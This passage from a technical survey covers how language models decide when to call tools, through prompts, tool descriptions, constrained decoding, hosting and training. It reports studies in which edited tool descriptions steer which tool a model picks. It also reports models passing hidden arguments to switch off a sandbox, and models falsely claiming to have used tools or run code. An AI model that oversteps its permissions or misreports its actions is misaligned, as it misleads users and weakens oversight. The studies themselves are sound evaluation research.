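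Stating a price in the prompt also did little to direct searches to the questions where they would help most. The models were poor at picking those questions, and their choices got worse as the budget allowed more searches. Software can easily enforce a limit by refusing further calls, but then whichever questions came last would get no searches.

### Tool descriptions

The model also reads a description of each tool, often written by someone other than the developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, makes it easy to add tools from many suppliers, along with whatever their descriptions contain.

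In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording of a tool's description affects whether a model uses it. They took BFCL requests that a single function can answer and gave the model two copies of that function, identical except for an edited description on one. They ran every request with the copies in both orders because position also has a strong effect. When the descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the first copy correctly on 80% of requests and the second on 14%.

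The table shows the share of requests on which each model correctly used the edited copy, followed by the share for the original. A model could use both.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "This function should be called whenever possible." | 72% / 24% | 50% / 25% |
| A claim to be the most effective function, plus "whenever possible" | 78% / 11% | 67% / 9% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 80% / 19% | 48% / 27% |
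| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55% / 42% | 39% / 37% |
| An example of how to use the function | 47% / 42% | 47% / 29% |
| Several edits combined | 76% / 6% | 70% / 6% |

None of these changes affects what the function does. The models also differed in what swayed them. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred a function that claimed to be actively maintained, while Qwen2.5-7B preferred one with an example. Even a reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was swayed. It used the copy that claimed to be the most effective on 87% of requests and never used the original.

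The experiment tests which tool a model picks, not whether it can tell when a call is needed. Every request needed the function, and the share of requests that GPT-4.1 handled correctly stayed between about 78% and 81% in nearly all conditions. The edits moved calls from one copy to the other without noticeably changing the total. An easy way to test the decision to call would be to offer one function, with and without the phrase "whenever possible", on requests that need no tool. If the phrase has the same effect there, a supplier promoting its own tool could raise a model's false-positive rate without the developer changing the prompt.

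Tool descriptions can also help, and Anthropic advises developers to make them extremely detailed. A good description can include information that "only if necessary" does not, such as which records a database contains and which it lacks. The benefit of length alone is less clear. In Faghih and colleagues' test, longer descriptions increased GPT-4.1's use of a function from 37% for the original to 49%, but had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

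The same reasoning applies to the developer's instructions. None of the five When2Tool prompts explains which tasks call for a tool. A developer could explain this with a rule such as "always read the patient's record before answering a question about a prescription". Separate rules could also set a low threshold for reading records and a high one for sending money. Rates of spurious calls were low in Soni's test, whose prompt included guidance on when to call a tool. This suggests that such guidance may help, but Soni's results don't include a comparison without it.

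### Letting software improve the prompt

Writing and testing such rules by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. *A Joint Optimization Framework for Enhancing Efficiency of Tool Utilization* (Wu, Meij and Yilmaz, 2025) uses feedback written in ordinary language to refine the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions together, without changing the model's weights. According to the summary in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, the method reduced the number of calls by up to 70%.

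That is a large saving for a method without any training, and it shows that prompting can do more than hand-written prompts like the five in When2Tool. But the saving is a best case, and the same summary describes the method as improving calls that a task already requires, not as deciding whether to call at all. An agent that now finds a flight in three searches instead of ten might still search when asked a simple question it could answer without searching.

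Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *JTPRO*, also optimise both the instructions and the tool descriptions. They found that this worked better, and more robustly, than optimising either alone. This makes sense because the model reads both as one context. A general rule in the instructions can conflict with a claim in a tool's description, and an optimiser that edits only one of them can't remove the conflict.

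The score in *JTPRO* rewards choosing the right tool and filling in its arguments correctly, judged against a reference set of calls. It doesn't measure missed and unneeded calls separately. An optimiser can improve only what its score measures, so one meant to correct when a model calls tools would need some requests that require a tool and some that don't, with penalties for both missed and unneeded calls.

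### Instructions that outlast their purpose

Anthropic's guides for developers show that a prompt can easily change a model's behaviour, and that the right prompt can change quickly. *Prompting best practices*, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, advises developers to give the model a role and says that even a single sentence makes a difference. *Claude 4 best practices*, which covers the earlier Claude 4 models, reported that a little prompting could raise the use of parallel calls, in which a model makes several calls at once, to about 100%.

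Strong encouragement of that kind can become a problem in a later model. *Claude prompting best practices*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's guidance, advises developers using Claude Opus 4.6 to delete the instruction "if in doubt, use tool", which once made up for missed calls, because it now causes too many unneeded ones. The notes also recommend replacing instructions to use a tool by default with instructions to use it when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem.

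*Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that developers build assumptions about what a model can't do alone into the software around it, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Accordingly, an edition of Anthropic's prompting guide that covers Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 opens with the behavioral differences Anthropic found in those two models and what developers should change.

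These recommendations were published without recall or false-positive rates, so they don't show how large the effect is. But they match the differences between models in When2Tool, where the same wording lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 16 points and Qwen3-32B's by less than one. Writing a prompt is easy, but it takes more work to retest it on requests that need a tool and requests that don't whenever the model or its set of tools changes.

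## Strict call formats and what they do to the decision

A prompt can make a model more or less inclined to call a tool, but the software around the model either runs a call or doesn't, depending on whether the text is in the required format. Many applications have a strict interface, meaning a parser and validator that accept a call only if its markers, tool name and arguments match the specification exactly.

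### How a small change flips the outcome

Under greedy decoding, a model opens a call only if the trigger token has a higher logit than every other token. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over all tokens.

Suppose a user asks for 4,817 × 926 and the model has a calculator. Only three tokens have a real chance of coming first: the trigger token (logit 2.0), "To" as in "To calculate this" (2.5), and "The" (1.5). The table shows what happens when the trigger token's logit rises by 0.21 or 0.84. These are the average increases that Wang and colleagues produced by steering at two strengths.

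| Change to the trigger token's logit | Trigger token | "To" | "The" | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 51% | 19% | Direct answer |
| +0.21 | 35% | 47% | 17% | Direct answer |
| +0.84 | 51% | 36% | 13% | Tool call |

The smaller increase raises the probability of a call but leaves the output unchanged, while any increase that takes the probability above 0.5 produces a call. If the software instead sampled tokens at random according to these probabilities, the share of runs with a call would rise from 31% to 35% and then 51%. Under greedy decoding, a request just below the threshold produces the same missed call as one far below it.

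### Checks on the rest of the call

Once the marker appears, the text after it must also be valid. Wang and colleagues' validator first checks that the text can be read as JSON, a common format for structured data, or as a Python expression. It then checks that the tool's name is on the permitted list and that the arguments are present and in the right format. The next table shows how the multiplication request could fail at each point.

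| Output | Result |
|---|---|
| "To calculate this, multiply 4,817 by 926" | No marker, so no call |
| Marker, then `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expression": "4817*926"}` | Invalid syntax: the final brace is missing |
| Marker, then `{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"expression": "4817*926"}}` | Invalid name: no such tool exists |
| Marker, then `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {}}` | Invalid arguments: nothing to calculate |
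| Marker, then `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expression": "4817*962"}}` | Valid call, but two digits are swapped and the answer is wrong |

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why a model may not produce a working call even when its hidden state indicates that it needs a tool. The trigger token has to score higher than ordinary words early in the response. A small formatting error makes the whole call fail, because validators reject calls that are only partly correct. And prompts that specify a format can stop working when the tools, their specifications or the rest of the context change.

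Their results best support the early-competition explanation. In the baseline test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model missed most of the calls it needed because it didn't write the marker that opens a call. Of the 25 calls it did open, 24 were well formed and named a permitted tool. The call format stayed the same throughout these tests, so they provide no direct evidence about changing tools.

### Missing calls and invalid calls

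Writing a malformed call is a different error from not attempting one, and it needs a different remedy. Making a model more likely to call tools would do little to fix a missing brace. But a benchmark can easily merge the two errors, depending on how it defines a call.

For example, suppose 100 requests need a tool, and a model writes 60 valid calls, 15 malformed ones and 25 direct answers. Its recall is 75% if any output with the marker counts as a call, but 60% if only valid calls count. On another 100 requests that need no tool, it writes 20 valid calls and 5 malformed ones, so its false-positive rate is 25% under the first rule and 20% under the second. Counting only valid calls therefore understates how often the model attempts a call.

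Wang and colleagues use both rules in the same paper. Their tests count any output containing the marker as a call, but their formal definition requires a call that the parser can read. Under either rule, the Llama models that described calls in ordinary language would appear to have decided to answer directly.

### Forcing the output into the right format

Constrained decoding prevents malformed calls. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes how a program checks at each step which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The model then picks from the remaining tokens, and its weights don't change.

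*Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that this can't reduce a model's expected accuracy if the correct output is among those allowed. Let Y* be the correct output, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of the model's probability that falls on allowed tokens at each step towards it. Then

P(Y* with the constraint) = P(Y* without it) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at a step, is at most 1, so the constraint never lowers the probability of the correct output. If the correct call starts at 40%, and Z is 0.8 at one step and 1 at the others, the constraint raises that 40% to 50%. But a wrong call that passes through the same step also gains, say from 20% to 25%, so the constraint removes invalid outputs without favouring the correct one among those that remain.

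*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared models from four families on BFCL with and without a format constraint. The Llama and Mistral models already produced only valid calls, and the constraint didn't change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised the share of outputs in a valid format by 15.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.5.

A constraint can also make a model worse at declining to call. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests from Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Each request appeared once with a list of ten tools that included the right one and once with a list that didn't, where the correct answer was "None". The models answered either freely or under a constraint that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The table gives the results in English.

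| Model | Correctly declined, free | Correctly declined, constrained | Right tool, free | Right tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

All three models picked the right tool more often under the constraint, but they also declined less often when no tool was suitable. Every constrained output was either a tool name or "None", so a model that failed to decline had to name an irrelevant tool. The smallest model did this on 64.5% of the requests it should have declined. When the requests were translated into Korean, the 1.7B model again declined much less often, while the other two changed little.

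Much of the improvement in picking tools came from making the answers readable. Lee also tested free answers cut off after the first line. For the 4B model, this cutoff accounted for 54 of the 60 points gained, probably because its longer answers named several tools, which the scoring counted as wrong. On requests that should have been declined, the constraint corrected 698 wrong one-line answers across all the models. Of these answers, 545 were unreadable. Lee concludes that a constraint "leaves the judgment as it was", although it also made the models more likely to name a tool than when they answered freely.

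The proof assumes a single correct output, so the losses don't contradict it. In the free condition, Lee accepted any answer that gave "None" before naming a tool, even if it began with an explanation. The constraint rules out explanations, so the model has to choose between "None" and a tool at the first token.

### When the constraint forbids the call

Developers often want the final answer in JSON too, so that another program can read it. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that requiring JSON can stop a model from calling tools at all. Their company's agent worked normally until they required its answers to follow a JSON specification, and then it stopped searching for information.

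They traced the cause through SGLang, a program for serving models. The constraint applied from the first token of the response and required JSON that began with a brace. A Qwen tool call begins with an angle bracket, so the trigger token's probability was zero, however likely a call would have been without the constraint.

Li and colleagues tested six open models and one commercial model on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. According to Lee, every open model went from always calling a tool to never calling one, and retraining didn't help. Some models wrote JSON with a field stating that they needed a search, and others filled in "Simulated Web Search Results".

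An evaluator who looked only at the outputs would count these as missed calls and might blame the model. A better parser wouldn't have helped, because the raw output contained no calls. Letting the model use its tools first and applying the constraint only to the final answer restored the calls.

### Permitting, requiring or forbidding a call

A developer can also control calls through a setting. The usual options let the model choose, force it to call a tool (vLLM's "required") or prevent it from calling one (vLLM's "none"). Forcing or preventing calls doesn't help to decide which requests need a tool.

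These settings are still useful when a developer has a firm rule, such as the earlier one that the model must read a patient's record before answering a question about a prescription. The software can then enforce the rule instead of leaving the decision to the model.

A requirement to call a tool can fail if it conflicts with another constraint. In Li and colleagues' tests, some models made no call under the JSON constraint even when the setting required one.

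Requiring a call can also remove the reasoning that would normally come before it. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that when models had to submit their answers through a function call, accuracy on reasoning problems fell to 10%, 50 points lower than with step-by-step reasoning. The models wrote the call's arguments without first working through the problem.

A format that requires a tool call can include a tool that does nothing, which the model can choose when no real tool is needed. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) mentions this option but doesn't test it. The "None" option in Lee's experiment gave models a similar choice, but small models still often chose an unsuitable tool.

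### Choosing tools in plain language

Johnson and colleagues instead removed the strict format from the decision. In their method, one model receives the request, generates reasoning about which tools are relevant, and lists every tool by name, followed by "yes" or "no". A simple parser looks for these words and runs the chosen tools. A separate step then generates the reply.

They compared this with ordinary structured calls on ten models. One scenario was customer service for a music venue, with seven tools, and the other was mental health support, with eight. Each had 16 invented messages. Of the 32 messages, 6 needed no tool, 12 needed one and 14 needed several. The models answered each message five times under each of two versions of the prompts, which made 6,400 trials across both methods. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

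Average accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% in plain language. All ten models improved, as these examples show.

| Model | Structured calls | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% | 72% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% |

Johnson and colleagues also had a small OpenAI model reword all the system prompts and tool descriptions. Plain language was still more accurate than structured calls, and its results varied less, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 points while that of structured calls rose slightly. Plain language therefore didn't make average accuracy less sensitive to wording.

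| Prompts | Structured accuracy | Plain-language accuracy | Structured standard deviation | Plain-language standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 89.6% | 22.9 points | 10.2 points |
| Reworded | 69.9% | 85.3% | 17.8 points | 11.6 points |

The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from dropping the strict format, because the new method also separates the decision from the reply and has the model think first and consider every tool in turn. A version with the same checklist in JSON would isolate the effect of the format.

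The scoring also treats a missing tool and an extra one as the same failure, so we can't tell from the overall gain which error became rarer. But Johnson and colleagues report that structured calls failed more often on messages that needed several tools, which suggests some of the gain came from fewer missed calls.

The tests covered only single messages, and none of the tools took arguments, so a real system would still need a way to supply an account number or a date. The method also adds a separate selection step to every request, which makes replies slower when no tool is needed, although it used 31% fewer tokens overall.

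### New wording, similar tools and other formats

A model can also respond differently when a request is reworded without changing its substance. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded requests from BFCL and separately added tools similar to the right one. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance fell by 13% to 19%. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) attributes much of the loss from rewording to argument values, so missed calls weren't the main cause.

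Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models on 199 requests with 22 kinds of change. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding a similar tool, or another tool with the same name, usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading names and descriptions of cost or speed lowered it by about 40 points, often because a model picked a tool whose name suggested efficiency although its description listed a higher cost. All these requests needed a tool, so the test did not measure unneeded calls.

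The format of the call can matter more than the wording of the request. BFCL's fourth version tests this, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running the benchmark. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) compared JSON calls with Python ones on BFCL requests. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 22.4% for Dream and from 59.6% to 50.3% for LLaDA. Both are diffusion models, which don't have to write tokens from left to right, so conventional models may respond differently.

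Some developers try to prevent this dependence during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports training a family of open models on all nine combinations of three tool-description formats and three call formats, to avoid overfitting to one syntax.

### The same model on different hosts

An open model's call rate can also depend on which company runs it. Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi K2 models, sent 4,000 requests to its own service and to other hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports how many responses contained a call, how many of those calls were valid, and how closely each host's decisions to call matched the official service's. An F1 score measures this agreement, treating the official service's decisions as correct. The table shows some results from November 2025.

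| Model and host | Responses with a call | Valid calls | Agreement with official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 0905, Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | 84% (repeated runs) |
| K2 0905, Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 100% | 76% (repeated runs) |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 3,657 | 83% | 68% |

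Validity and the decision to call varied separately across providers. The provider Together called tools about as often as the official service, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Groq's calls were all valid, but the published figures imply that it made only about 63% of the calls the official service made. Chutes made nearly all the calls the official service made, plus about 1,700 extra ones.

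The official service's decisions also vary from run to run, so it is an imperfect standard. Agreement of 84% between runs with similar numbers of calls means that about one call in six has no counterpart in the other run. Moonshot AI didn't judge whether each request needed a tool, so some of Chutes's extra calls may have been useful.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running K2, shows how such differences arise. On vLLM, the model at first produced only 218 valid calls, compared with 1,286 on the official service. The main fault was in the template that assembles the prompt. vLLM had left out the text that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The template also mishandled empty messages, and the parser rejected some calls because of how the model had numbered them.

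The template had caused most of the missing calls. Repairing it required no change to the model's weights and raised the number of valid calls to 1,007. The decisions to call then matched the official ones about as well as repeated official runs match one another. But 24% of calls were still invalid, some because they were for tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Moonshot AI's own service prevents such calls with constrained decoding, which vLLM lacked at the time.

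Hosting faults may also have affected the plain-language experiment, because Johnson and colleagues ran all their open models through Together. Kimi K2 gained 50 points in that experiment, and part of the gain may have come from avoiding a faulty setup for structured calls. This is uncertain because the two tests may have used different versions of K2.

The hosts in the table may since have corrected their faults, but Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the later Kimi K2.6, still describes differences between the company's own service and other hosts as widespread. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) also found that hosts of the same open model can differ in quality and that their performance drifts over time. A developer who measures recall and the false-positive rate on one host should therefore measure them again after moving to another.

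### Calls after a tool error

A valid call may still fail when it runs, and the model then has to decide whether to make another. Zhou and colleagues tested this by replacing the result of the first call with an error, such as a timeout or denied access. Accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. The drop wasn't always smaller for larger models. Qwen3-8B lost 29 points, while Qwen3-32B lost 38.

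One model with 3 billion parameters failed in 808 of 1,194 cases. In 428 of these it made a wrong call, usually to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In the other 380 it made no further call, and often told the user to try again later.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the same base model on requests with misleading descriptions, similar tools and typing errors, but no tool errors. The new version failed in 702 cases. It omitted the second call in about 240 of them, down from 380, and made a wrong call in about 462, up from 428. Zhou and colleagues attribute both changes to greater persistence, which turned some omitted calls into successful ones and others into wrong ones.

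The scoring gives a model credit only for making the correct call again. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but if access was refused, the same call may keep failing, and it may be better to tell the user about the problem.

### Valid calls that can't do the job

A validator can also catch a model that adds an argument the tool's description doesn't list. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026), presented at an AAAI symposium, tested whether 16 models would do this to gain extra powers. In one test, the user asked the model to run code outside its sandbox, a restricted environment. The tool's description mentioned no way to do so, but the software would have accepted a hidden argument that switched the sandbox off.

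Such arguments appeared in six of 768 tests (0.78%), all from three small open models. The rate fell from 0.93% to 0.60% with a stricter prompt, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The usual rate may be even lower, because the standard prompt told models to try their best even if the tool didn't list the ability they needed.

A more common problem was a valid call that couldn't do what the user asked. In the sandbox example, Llama 3.1 8B called the tool with permitted arguments and then told the user that the code would run outside the sandbox. Alam and colleagues found claims or intentions of this kind in 66% of responses. That figure is less certain because it relies on a keyword list and an older OpenAI model as judge, and some of the users' requests contained the same keywords.

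The call in the sandbox example was irrelevant because the tool as described couldn't meet the request. The model should have told the user this. A strict interface would still accept the call, since its syntax, tool name and arguments were correct.

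## How training creates the errors and how retraining changes them

Training sets a model's weights, which prompts, settings and call formats leave unchanged. Two common kinds of training can make a model call tools too readily. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

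### Examples that nearly all end in a call

Ross and colleagues point out that public data sets for teaching tool use contain many examples in which the model calls a tool and few in which it has tools but shouldn't call one. Two popular sets, APIGen and Hermes, have no requests that the available tools can't handle or that leave out a detail the tool requires.

The bell-curve model from the first section shows how a lopsided set can shift a model's threshold. Suppose the training set has r examples that end in a call for every one that doesn't. A model that fits this set will call whenever a call is the likelier continuation, which puts its threshold at

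c = d/2 − ln(r)/d.

If the examples are evenly split, r is 1 and the threshold lies halfway between the two groups. For the invented model with a d of 1.35, the threshold is then 0.68, recall is 75% and the false-positive rate is 25%. If 95% of the examples end in a call, r is 19 and the threshold drops to about −1.5, which raises recall to almost 100% and the false-positive rate to 93%. The model still tells the requests apart as well as before, but it calls more often because it has learned that calls are common.

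Ross and colleagues trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on a blend of public datasets. On BFCL's irrelevance tests, the models still made a call on 59% and 64% of requests.

Unbalanced training examples can't explain every error, though. On When2Call, the Qwen and xLAM models often correctly did not call a tool but then gave the wrong kind of reply.

### Rewards that ignore the number of calls

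In reinforcement learning for maths or search, the model typically makes several attempts at each problem, known as rollouts. A program scores each one, and a common algorithm called GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer. The table shows four invented attempts to work out how many eggs are in 14 boxes of 6.

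| Attempt | Calls | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 14 by 6 in its head | 0 | 84 | 1 | +1 |
| Multiplies in Python, then repeats the call twice to check | 3 | 84 | 1 | +1 |
| Makes a slip in mental arithmetic | 0 | 74 | 0 | −1 |
| Adds 14 and 6 in Python | 1 | 20 | 0 | −1 |

Both correct attempts earn the same reward, so training reinforces three calls as strongly as none.

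This explains why training doesn't remove needless calls, but not why it would add more. Zeng and colleagues argue that a model maximising its reward should call a tool when

P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > (λ/R) × extra cost,

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero, so a call is worth making even if it raises the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point. This argument doesn't cover problems on which tools make the model less accurate, as they did on easy problems for most of the models Zeng and colleagues tested. On those problems, even an outcome-only reward should discourage calls. The model may instead carry over a habit it learned on harder problems.

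Zeng and colleagues tracked this training in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the models practised competition maths with a Python interpreter and a reward based only on the outcome. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's turns with a tool call rose from 2.2 to 6.8. All three models ended up above what the researchers considered a reasonable maximum, estimated from 1,024 attempts per problem before the reinforcement learning. But a model that has learned to solve harder problems may need more calls than before.

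Zeng and colleagues also report a 65% increase in tool-call turns during training. This is much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter model's increase, but it matches the gap they found between finished models on easy GSM8K problems. The four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls per problem, against 0.86 for the other open models. ReTool-32B accounts for almost all of that difference, since it averaged 3.09 calls while the other three averaged 0.87.

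Some of the extra calls were useful. After training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 1.0 to 0.5 calls per problem on GSM8K, but from 1.4 to 3.2 on the 2024 AIME, where its accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. An outcome-only reward can therefore lead a model to concentrate its calls on problems where they help. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a similar benefit on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where reinforcement learning raised the number of calls from less than one per attempt to about one and accuracy improved as well.

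### Learning the wrong reason to call

Training can also teach a model to call a tool because of an irrelevant feature of the prompt. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from Python. In one run, they added the line "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]" to every factual question and no maths problems. They then tested the model on new maths problems with and without the line.

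The model searched the web on 40% of GSM8K problems with the line and on 1% without it. On a harder set of maths problems, the rates were 23% and 3%. An ordinary instruction to put the final answer between tags had a similar effect. When Yang and colleagues attached it to the factual questions, needless searches rose by 22 percentage points on the harder set and by 9.5 on GSM8K. The source line hardly affected accuracy, so a test that checked only answers would have missed the problem.

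The effect depended on what the model had learned. When lines that looked like Python code were attached to the maths problems, the model made few additional Python calls on factual questions. It had improved greatly at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue becomes linked to a tool only once the model can use the tool well. The cue also has to suit the tool, since attaching the code-like lines to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

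The answer-tag instruction lost its effect when 70% or fewer of the training examples that contained it were factual questions, but at 80% it still added about 12 points on the harder set. Varying the wording of training prompts may therefore be an easy safeguard. The exact cut-off is uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

### Reasoning training and invented tools

Yin and colleagues' *The Reasoning Trap* examines whether training a model to reason makes it worse at recognising that it lacks a suitable tool. Their benchmark has two requests for each of 296 tools. One names a tool, such as a restaurant address finder, but the prompt provides no tools. The other describes a task without naming a tool, and the only tool provided is irrelevant. Two people reviewed the requests and removed any that a model could partly answer from memory.

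Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses. It counts a response as a hallucination if it uses or claims to have an unavailable tool, uses the irrelevant tool, or answers the question directly. The rates therefore include made-up answers as well as spurious calls. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used the address finder and gave the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues trained two versions of this model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, while the other called tools directly. The data, reward and settings were otherwise the same.

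| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, and a model that uses tools well may be more prone to use them where it shouldn't, as Yang and colleagues found. SynTool also provides the necessary tools for every task, so training never includes a task the model should decline. Yin and colleagues saved copies of the model throughout training, and comparing the final direct-calling version with a copy of the reasoning version that had the same reward would help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning the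 task better.

Two other experiments support the link with reasoning more clearly. Yin and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K problems without any tools, and both hallucination rates rose as its maths improved. They also tested Qwen3 models, which have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. With an irrelevant tool available, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, or from about 107 requests to 168. With no tool available, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, only about four more requests. Qwen3-32B's rates also rose, by about 4 percentage points in each test.

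Yin and colleagues also tested other abilities after the SynTool training with reasoning. The model lost 2.6 and 1.4 points on two instruction-following tests, while its score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. By the usual measure, it had improved at calling tools, even though it now almost never declined a request when it had no suitable tool.

Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause in the model's hidden states, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of states match. After the maths training, similarity to the original model stayed above 0.9 on maths problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. The training had therefore changed how the model processed tool requests, even though it included none. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully explain why the hallucinations increased.

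As a remedy, they tried telling the model in the prompt that it must not use any tool the prompt didn't provide. This hardly helped, as the hallucination rates were still 87.5% and 98.9%, and the SynTool reward fell slightly, to 0.44.

### Adding examples of when not to call

If the training data has too few examples in which the model correctly makes no call, an obvious remedy is to add more. Ross and colleagues first tried this by randomly pairing tool descriptions with unrelated instructions. The 4-billion-parameter model improved on When2Call, but it became too cautious and did worse on BFCL requests that needed a call.

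The next training set used examples generated in the same way as When2Call's, in which the tool nearly fits or the user has left out a detail. The best mix had two examples with a call for every one without. The 4-billion-parameter model now made a call on 32.5% of BFCL's irrelevance tests, down from 59%, but its score on requests that needed a call still fell, from 57.9% to 51.7%.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which had called tools too rarely and on the wrong requests. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

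| Training | Recall | False-positive rate | d | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 14.6% | −0.15 | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 58.3% | 45.8% | 0.32 | 65% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 45.0% | 52.0% | −0.18 | 58% |

At rank 16, the model got slightly better at telling when a call was needed, but most of the change was in how often it called. The results look weaker if only calls in a valid format count. If the same share of calls was valid whether or not a call was needed, recall would be about 38% and the false-positive rate about 30%. At rank 8, the model was still no better than chance at deciding when to call.

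Wang and colleagues report better results for three other fine-tuning methods. The best was Q-LoRA, which trains the same kind of addition on a compressed copy of the model. Its recall was 31.5% and its false-positive rate was 11.9%, both better than without training. However, the published figures for these methods are inconsistent. For example, Q-LoRA's precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.44, but the paper gives 0.47. LoRA and Q-LoRA are so similar that the large gap between their false-positive rates may be due more to how Wang and colleagues trained them than to the methods themselves.

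They also warn that repeated fine-tuning can erode a model's general abilities and that developers may have to retrain whenever their tools change. Their comparison covers only tool calling, so it doesn't measure any loss of general abilities.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports fine-tuning three models on 900 When2Tool tasks. Each model was trained on its own direct answers to the tasks it could solve without tools, and on full runs with tools for the rest.

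| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2% | 91.0% | 2,709 | 2,211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% | 91.3% | 2,118 | 2,140 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 81.7% | 3,708 | 3,777 |

All three models became more accurate, but only the smallest made noticeably fewer calls. More data didn't change this. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B went from 0.94 calls per task to 1.00 with full fine-tuning and stayed at 0.94 with LoRA. The researchers limit this conclusion to the training recipes they tested.

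The total number of calls can't establish their inference that the models didn't learn when to call a tool. A model that stopped calling on easy tasks and started calling on hard ones could make as many calls as before and answer more tasks correctly. Recall and the false-positive rate would show whether this happened. If the models didn't learn the decision, one reason may be that this training rewards matching every token of the example, so the token that opens a call has little weight in a long response.

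Xu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning in a 2025 paper on when to skip tools. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, their simulated tools always return the correct answer. An unneeded call to such a tool can waste time but can't mislead the model the way a real search sometimes does.

### Learning from pairs of responses

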